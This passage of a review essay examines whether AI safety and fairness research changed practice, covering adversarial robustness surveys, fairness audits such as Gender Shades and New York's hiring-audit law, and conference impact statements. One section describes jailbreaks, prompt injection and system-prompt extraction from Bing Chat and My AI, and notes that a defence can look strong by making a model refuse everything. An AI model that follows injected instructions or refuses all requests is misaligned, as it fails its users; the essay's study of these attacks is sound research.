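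Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, recruiting them without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Three had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms.

Ignorance was part of the problem, but participants also described tight deadlines, research papers that were hard to turn into working software, and companies where nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Several wanted something close to a safe default, with defences included in the libraries and cloud services they already used.

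Researchers released software but often stopped maintaining it. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 public tools in January 2026 and found that developers had updated only five in the previous 180 days. CleverHans, one of the best known, had more than 6,400 GitHub stars but no recent changes. The median tool became inactive after about 3.4 years. An inactive tool may still work, but the libraries it depends on and the attacks it should test for keep changing.

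Practitioners may also have had good reasons to ignore much of the research. RobustBench assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, and only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect their model and submit inputs to it. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that don't require seeing inside the model. Many of these systems limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries, while most of the attacks in the literature needed more. Keeping a model secret makes an attack harder, but it isn't complete protection because adversarial examples can transfer between networks.

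*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the newest and smallest of these studies, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to show whether awareness has grown since the earlier studies, but the result fits what Mink and colleagues heard from practitioners who regarded security as somebody else's field.

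### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this trade-off is unavoidable in one simple setting. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore those faint patterns, so it loses the useful information they carry.

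Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures and the type of attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but leaving those out still gave average losses of 4 to 14 points. Bunzel also complains that papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored, so a company reading them can't tell how much accuracy it would lose.

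A rough calculation shows why a company might decline to use a robust model. In the most popular CIFAR-10 category, the robust models averaged 53.4% accuracy on attacked pictures and lost about 7.6 points of accuracy on ordinary ones. If an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 12% of the pictures (7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 53.4)). Few products are likely to face that many attacks. The answer changes if a mistake on an attacked picture does far more harm than one on an ordinary picture, as it would for face recognition on a locked door.

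Some practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough. But one participant said a bank would not, because less accurate predictions would lose it money. This is roughly what Rogers's theory of diffusion would predict, since adversarial training is complicated and its drawbacks are immediate, while its benefit is invisible unless someone attacks.

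### What carried over to language models

By contrast, frontier labs now routinely red-team their language models before release, attacking them to find weaknesses. They publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues named Facebook as the first company to set up an AI red team and described the practice as unexplored elsewhere.

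They look especially for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are pieces of text that get it to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Some people who study these attacks came from the earlier field. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the thirteen defences while at Google, has since moved to Anthropic.

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ICML published in 2026. The paper argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Mądry's formula helps to explain why. S was a small, precise set of changes for pictures, but almost any text could be an attack on a language model, and some attackers can retrain the model itself, so S no longer has a useful limit. The loss L was also simple when the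 aim was to avoid a wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

Finding the worst case is also harder. A program can adjust a colour value gradually, but it has to replace words whole. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Developers still use a weaker form of adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks that have already succeeded, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will resist new ones.

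Evaluation has become less reliable as well. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. A defence can look excellent if it makes the model refuse everything. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on adversarial robustness may fail to produce meaningful progress. Their strongest argument is that progress is hard to measure. This difficulty wouldn't prevent a model from becoming safer, but it is a serious problem for the plan to turn safety into tasks with a score. Researchers created such tasks for image models and still haven't made those models robust to adversarial attacks. They don't yet agree on what to score for language models.

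### How much came from norms, and how much from attacks?

Adversarial robustness research influenced some groups more than others. Nearly all the researchers who proposed defences changed their testing methods. Many ordinary practitioners had heard of the problem by 2023, but very few had done anything about it. The frontier labs changed how they test models before release, but current defences are weak, so it is uncertain how much safer the finished systems are.

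Visible attacks seem to explain much of what companies did. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Only two chose adversarial examples, despite the thousands of papers about them. The interviewers suspected that respondents remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release.

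Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found a similar pattern among 139 practitioners. Organisations had more safeguards if someone had already got around their AI systems, or if they expected an attack. Only five people described a real attack that exploited machine learning itself, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. The survey can't prove that attacks caused the safeguards, since a company with better safeguards may notice more attacks. Many of the safeguards were general measures, such as documentation and plans for handling incidents.

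Among the people Mink and colleagues interviewed, only a defence contractor could recall an assignment that explicitly dealt with adversarial attacks. The contractor's team encountered such attacks "all the time" and had to persuade its data suppliers that the attacks were real. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory predicts this pattern before a tipping point, when people act only where somebody is pushing for the norm. Here, the team pushed for it because they had experienced attacks themselves.

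Language models made attacks much easier for the public to see. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how people extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI in 2023. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now ranks prompt injection first among risks to language model applications. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security staff call indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents, and that companies now offer filters to detect it.

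Research probably affected how companies responded more than whether they responded. By the time these attacks reached the public, the field had learned that a defence deserves little trust until someone who understands it has tried to break it, and it had trained people who could do that. Without those people, companies would surely still have tested their chatbots, but they might have spent years repeating the mistakes that researchers made with images. The response is still uneven. Swept AI, which tests such systems for clients, has found deployed AI agents that, given a single prompt, reveal which tools they can use and demonstrate them.

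## Did fairness research change how systems are built?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups justly, for example whether a hiring program turns down qualified women more often than qualified men. Fairness researchers had to persuade engineers to spend time on harms that fall mostly on other people, much the same task as getting ordinary practitioners to care about AI safety. Within about a decade they had their own conference, free software, colleagues inside the largest companies and a law in New York City.

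Fairness researchers also faced the difficulty that people who sincerely want a fair program can disagree about what it would do. Robustness researchers mostly avoided this problem because everyone agrees that a picture of a panda shows a panda.

### Two definitions that conflict

Suppose a court uses a program that labels defendants as high or low risk. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 30 of 100 will. Statisticians call these shares the base rates.

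One reasonable demand is that the labels should be equally reliable, so that "high risk" means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Another is that the program should have equal error rates, wrongly labelling the same share of non-reoffenders as high risk in each group and missing the same share of reoffenders. The table gives invented results for two programs, each built to meet one of these demands.

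| | Equally reliable labels: group A | Equally reliable labels: group B | Equal error rates: group A | Equal error rates: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 60 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Of these, how many reoffend | 42 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 40 (80%) | 24 (63%) |
| Harmless people labelled high risk | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

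If the labels are equally reliable for both groups, a person in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely as one in group B to be labeled "high risk". If the error rates are equal instead, that unfairness disappears, but "high risk" then means an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and 63% in group B, so a judge who treats the label the same way for everyone will be too harsh on group B.

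A better program wouldn't solve this unless it were perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves the point for scores between 0 and 1, and the main step is short. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its harmless members and y the average score of its reoffenders. If the scores are reliable, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and so on, which means that the average score across the whole group must equal b:

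(1 − b)x + by = b, and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = b ÷ (1 − b)

To treat the groups alike, the program must have the same x and y for both. The left side of the last equation is then the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which is possible only if the base rates are equal. The one exception is x = 0 and y = 1, when the program predicts perfectly and the division is undefined.

This conflict was behind a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts used in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who didn't. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. The two sides used different definitions of fairness,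 and COMPAS couldn't have satisfied both because the base rates in the data differed between the two groups. The base rates were also open to dispute, since the data recorded arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

Hendrycks and Woodside's plan for safety relied on turning problems into tasks that could be scored. In the COMPAS case, researchers could easily calculate either score, but someone still had to decide whether it was worse to jail harmless people or to release dangerous ones. Many safety questions probably involve similar choices.

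### What happened when researchers named companies

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru avoided most of this difficulty in *Gender Shades* (2018) by choosing a task where the right answer was fairly uncontroversial. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed this gap.

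In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies that the earlier audit hadn't covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate in *Gender Shades* | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
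| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is evidence of the fourth stage of uptake, because the finished systems behaved differently. It also suggests that publicity mattered more than knowledge. Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* months earlier, yet their programs were still about as bad as the named companies' had been. But two companies make a small comparison group, and their programs may have been even worse before. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to a public set of photographs.

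The three named companies also probably gave up little to make this improvement. Their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they didn't have to sacrifice accuracy. Adopting robust image models would usually have meant losing some accuracy, which helps explain why fairness reached finished products here and robustness mostly didn't.

### Documentation spread further than testing

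Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades* at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Gebru also co-wrote two proposals for better documentation. One was for datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected, whom it covers and what it is unsuitable for. The other was for model cards, which describe a trained model, including its intended uses and how well it works for different groups. IBM and Microsoft released free toolkits that calculate fairness measures, and some conferences began to ask authors for impact statements.

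Model cards became common. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 (42.8%), and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Few voluntary norms have been as successful at the second stage of uptake, mentioning the idea in one's work.

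But most of the cards were incomplete. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. This means only about 7% of all the models came with a card that discussed limitations (0.428 × 0.174 = 0.074). Evaluation sections tended to give a single overall score, which would have hidden the errors that *Gender Shades* found. The 100 most downloaded models did better, with limitations sections on 39% of their cards and evaluation sections on 47%.

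The rarest section, on environmental impact, appeared on 2% of cards. Model-building software had automatically generated about 85% of those sections. This worked like a safe default, because people who downloaded the models got the information even if the developers had never thought about carbon emissions. The share of cards with sections on limitations and evaluation fell as the website grew.

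Developers also stood to benefit from writing good cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared them with 92 similar models that they left unchanged. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and weekly downloads rose moderately. Rogers's theory would predict rapid adoption of a practice this easy and useful, but developers may not have known it would help them.

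More recent figures look better, but they come from a much smaller sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how a model reaches its answers. The 90% figure doesn't replace the 15.4% from 2022 as an estimate for the whole website, because the two studies chose and scored cards differently. A card can also list several metrics without testing any group separately.

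### Why willing engineers did so little

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21% of those surveyed said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said it gave none. The researchers put a question about measurement to about a quarter of respondents. Of those, 23% said it was at least very accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. These figures are old, and they may have overstated teams' attention to fairness even then, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and people who care about fairness were probably more likely to respond.

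By that measure, perhaps a fifth of the people who were asked those questions had reached the third stage, changed methods. Of respondents whose teams had found no fairness issues, 80% thought there might be some they hadn't detected. Interviewees said their teams searched for security flaws in advance but usually waited for customers to complain about unfairness.

Part of the trouble was that most academic methods were designed to correct the model without changing the training data, while practitioners wanted help with the data. Among practitioners whose teams had tried to fix an unfair product, the most common remedy was collecting more data (73%). Researchers also assumed that companies knew each user's race or sex, but many didn't. One hiring team built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. There was a similar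 mismatch in adversarial robustness, where researchers assumed that attackers knew far more than most real ones do.

Companies responded partly by hiring specialists. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams. These specialists were norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Their colleagues were usually friendly, but few of the specialists had the authority to delay a product. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they were likely to reject a suggestion made shortly before a launch in order to meet the deadline. Companies rewarded staff for raising revenue or user numbers, and the benefits of fairness were hard to express in those terms.

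Frequent reorganisations made things worse, since the specialists depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. One specialist rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered instead to help them make a better product. This seems to have worked quite well, but it persuades people only when making a product fairer also makes it better.

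One director outside the ethics team told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements, so the study can't provide reliable percentages. It is better evidence of how a norm can fail among people who say they agree with it.

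### New York made bias audits a legal duty

A law might do better, since a manager can't put off a legal duty as easily as a colleague's suggestion. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare results by sex and race, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

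The audits are based on a figure called the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% without a posted audit broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself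 whether the law covers its use.

Employers also had good reasons not to publish audits, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use an unfavourable one as evidence. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suspecting that lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing such evidence. The largest possible fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Model cards had the opposite incentive, since a good one could bring its author more downloads. This difference may explain why a voluntary norm produced so many more public documents than a legal duty did, although the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

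Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, which replace the 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* as the best picture of what employers published. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit they could find. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but the figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios.

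Even a good ratio often meant little. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group being examined, and 28% could under a milder assumption. An employer could also rely on an audit that pooled other companies' data. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one had generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

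The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the main findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Staff at the city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the state auditors' test calls.

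The city's consumer and worker protection department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for offenders without a complaint. That refusal matters a great deal because applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

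Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money, more staff, and algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The results so far come from a weak law with weak enforcement, and a stronger version might do much better. Even the weak version led some employers to stop using hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), though their applicants didn't necessarily get fairer treatment from human recruiters.

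New York set no penalty for bad results, and federal law was supposed to supply one. But Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against hiring practices that disadvantage one group without good reason. Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces that rule. If it weakens, employers will have less to fear from publishing an unfavourable audit and less reason to fix the tool.

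### Did measurement help, or give companies cover?

Critics of corporate fairness work call much of it ethics washing, which means exaggerating a company's commitment to treating people fairly. Safetywashing is a later version of the same accusation. The critics argue that companies hired ethicists and published principles mainly to protect their reputations, and that fairness came to mean only what a toolkit could calculate. Comparing error rates doesn't settle whether a product should exist. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. Microsoft had largely fixed its gender classifier by 2018, but in 2022 it announced it would withdraw the feature.

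The New York audits give critics much to object to. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, though the public version apparently left out how many applicants were in each group. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, had warned in NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* that lax audits could lead to "fairwashing", in which nonsensical hiring programs get a stamp of approval.

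The reply is that companies acted when somebody gave them a number. The face-classification results are the best evidence, and people inside the companies often wanted more measurement. One ethics specialist thought a single fairness target from the chief executive "would have just changed everything". Engineers who tried fairness toolkits asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%. The toolkits couldn't be used to set that target, for the same reason that nobody could settle the COMPAS dispute by calculation, but the engineers who asked were at least willing to meet one.

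Both sides have a good case, partly because they are looking at different stages of uptake. The critics mostly point to principles, model cards and audit summaries, which belong to the second stage and spread much further than changes in method. Their opponents point to a few products that reached the fourth stage. The successes seem to differ from the failures in who controlled the measurement. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the photographs, needed nobody's permission to run the test and published the companies' names. In New York, the employer hires the auditor, may use other companies' data and decides whether the law applies to it.

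## Do impact statements and ethics reviews change research?

The best fairness audits came from outsiders whose only power over a company was to embarrass it. Conference organisers have more power over researchers, who need publications to build a career. Since 2020, organisers have used some of that power to make authors think about the harm their research could cause. Thousands have complied, but few seem to have changed their research as a result.

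### From a blog post to a checklist

The idea began as a 2018 blog post from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, which Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued as *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computer scientists wrote almost entirely about the benefits of their inventions. They wanted reviewers to require every paper to discuss its reasonable impacts, both good and bad, and support them with references. As a first test of which impacts were reasonable to include, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that the news media had covered heavily. For example, a paper proposing a new blockchain system would have to discuss how much electricity such systems use.

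Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good. But they wanted a researcher's repeated choice of such projects to count against them in hiring and promotion decisions, as plagiarism already does. They were therefore using the reviewers' demands to try to start a research norm. They mention the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, who complained that technology workers didn't even have a rehearsed answer when he asked about the downsides of their work. On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, the lack of even a bad excuse suggests that the workers had no norm of considering those downsides.

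NeurIPS adopted much of the proposal in 2020, when it required every author to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. The instructions were confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors on one page that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

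Reviewers that year could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Ethics advisers looked only at flagged papers with strong technical reviews, of which there were 13 among more than 9,000 submissions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

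The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021, after surveying authors, the NeurIPS organisers replaced it with a checklist on which authors state whether they discussed possible negative effects on society. They also allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds alone. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one, and ICML has referred authors to NeurIPS's ethics guidelines. This looks like the start of a norm cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, at least among the people who write the rules.

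NeurIPS's rules for 2026 are fairly mild. It still requires the checklist but no separate impact section. Reviewers can flag a paper for violating the conference's code of ethics, which, among other things, rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Volunteer ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but can't reject it, although the program chairs can in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the process isn't meant to punish anyone, and that it invited revised versions of papers it had rejected on ethical grounds.

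ICML has kept the impact statement, which doesn't count toward the eight-page limit, and asks authors to use it to address any copyrighted material in their datasets. ICLR reviewers can tick a box if a paper needs ethics review. Unlike the other two conferences, ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, so outsiders can check what happens after a reviewer flags a paper.

### What Prunkl and colleagues expected

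Prunkl and colleagues listed four possible benefits of impact statements. Researchers might anticipate harms sooner than outsiders, because they know the technical limits of their own methods. Governments, companies and other researchers could then act on the warnings. Authors would have to reflect on their work, which might eventually lead a generation of researchers to choose different projects. A large collection of statements would also show where the field agreed about risks, which would help people coordinate.

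They also listed six risks. Statements might be vague or biased. Asking a computer scientist to predict social consequences in a paragraph could trivialise a subject that has its own specialists. Researchers might resent the requirement and turn against ethics in general. Readers might feel falsely reassured by a statement that missed the main danger. The requirement could also suggest that ethics is something for each author to add at the end, and arguments about it could divide the field politically.

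An earlier British experiment provided some evidence for the first of these risks. Nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list the social and environmental risks of their projects. Very few addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and told interviewers afterwards that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

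Prunkl and colleagues also noticed a problem with timing. University review boards must approve research on human subjects before it starts, when the plan is still easy to change. A conference reviewer sees the paper after the research is finished. At that stage, adding a paragraph about privacy takes an hour, but collecting new data with people's consent could take months.

### What authors wrote

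Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the impact statements in all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of authors effectively opted out, with rates ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, but this is a crude measure because an author can describe a benefit without using either kind of word. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers and found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

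Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 impact statements and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, at 30%, followed by bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed jobs. Efficiency is mainly a technical benefit, and many authors who mentioned it didn't connect it to any effect on people. Some authors denied that their work could do any harm. Others wrote a positive statement and added a short warning at the end, for example that armies might use the method.

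*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found that 32.9% of papers at NeurIPS 2021 discussed their impact on society, compared with about 90% the year before, when a statement was compulsory. The drop is a rough test of whether researchers had absorbed the norm, because in 2021 the discussion had to fit within the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to make room, but authors could use it for something else. Even so, researchers who took the practice for granted wouldn't have abandoned it so quickly.

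Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements and found that 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, while five (2.2%) described something the authors had already done to reduce one. Across the whole conference, about a third of papers reached the second stage of uptake, mentioning the idea, but only about 0.7% reported a change in method (0.329 × 0.022 = 0.007). Some authors may have taken precautions without describing them, so 0.7% is probably too low, but unreported precautions probably don't explain such a large gap.

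Many of the other authors placed responsibility elsewhere, writing that malicious users might abuse the method, that practitioners should take care, or that the problem belonged to their whole subfield. In one paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, researchers acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy issues but expected their own work to add no new ones.

Liu and colleagues read all the public ethics reviews from 2021, 96 reviews of 50 papers, and found that reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem (about half of reviews) more often than to reduce it (27%). About 67% of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and 6% recommended removing something. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to fix the concerns but should be able to discuss them. In another case, the authors agreed to replace an image dataset that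 its creators had withdrawn, and explained that they had used it because an earlier ICLR paper had.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But NeurIPS only checked whether they had followed the advice when acceptance depended on it. Liu and colleagues also couldn't see the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, which probably included some of the most serious cases.

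### What happened to 446 flagged papers

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether authors do what ethics reviewers ask when no one can require it. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and 185,194 reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The original reviewers had no further influence over those 1,857 papers, so any lasting change would have to come from the authors.

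The later versions were difficult to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract and even its list of authors. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for variations on each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They found 6,618 candidates and narrowed these to 601 likely matches. After reading each pair of papers, they kept 446.

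For each pair, the four researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a new paragraph about limitations or harms as a change in wording. A change in procedure meant altering something like consent, oversight or access to the data. A change in methods meant different data, models, tests or experimental design.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
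|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Of the 446 papers, 76 (17%) showed a change to the research that reviewers had objected to, and 370 (83%) showed none. Some of the changes were substantial, such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests, or introducing consent procedures.

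To find out why most authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. They found that authors often conceded part of an ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concession out of the next version. Authors had an incentive to do this, since conceding might get the paper accepted and the next reviewers would probably never hear about it. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. At NeurIPS and ICML, authors can't upload a revised paper while they are answering reviewers, so they can only promise to make changes.

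Nishi and colleagues also sought interviews about all 25 papers, and three authors agreed. One thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third accepted some of the criticisms as fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation, and addressed it by cutting the disputed material. That author's team also went well beyond editing the text, recruiting 5,000 people to label the data again.

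### How much does the 17% figure show?

The 17-percentage-point figure may overstate the effect of flags, because there is no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers often add tests and documentation between submissions anyway. If 10% of authors would have made similar changes without a flag, flags account for only about 7 of the 17 points. A comparison with responses to technical criticism would help too. If authors also ignore most technical criticism after a rejection, the problem lies in how peer review works and has little to do with ethics.

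But the figure may also be too low. Nishi and colleagues traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers (446 of 1,857). Someone who gave up a surveillance project because of a flag would have made the biggest change possible, and the study would have missed it. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged submissions, which were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors may have changed more, because the conference still had some influence over them. And some researchers may obtain consent before they start because they expect reviewers to ask about it. This would prevent flags, so a study of flagged papers couldn't detect the benefit.

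Some flags are also mistaken. Nishi and colleagues chose their 25 cases to cover a range of situations, and in six the relevant practice was in place before the flag. The table doesn't distinguish authors who ignored a mistaken flag from those who ignored a valid one. If a third of the 446 flags were mistaken and led to no changes, then authors changed their research in response to 76 of about 297 valid flags, or 26%.

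The claim about dropped concessions has weaker support than the 17% figure. Nishi and colleagues don't count how often it happened, and 25 papers chosen for variety can't show how common it is among the rest. They also don't report how often the four coders agreed, though the line between new wording and a new procedure isn't always clear. The three authors who agreed to an interview may not be typical.

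Even allowing for these problems, flags probably don't usually redirect research. If the true figure were twice as high, about two thirds of these authors would still have left their work as it was. Timing, which worried Prunkl and colleagues, is probably a large part of the reason, since the authors had already collected their data and run their experiments.

### Could conferences make flags matter more?

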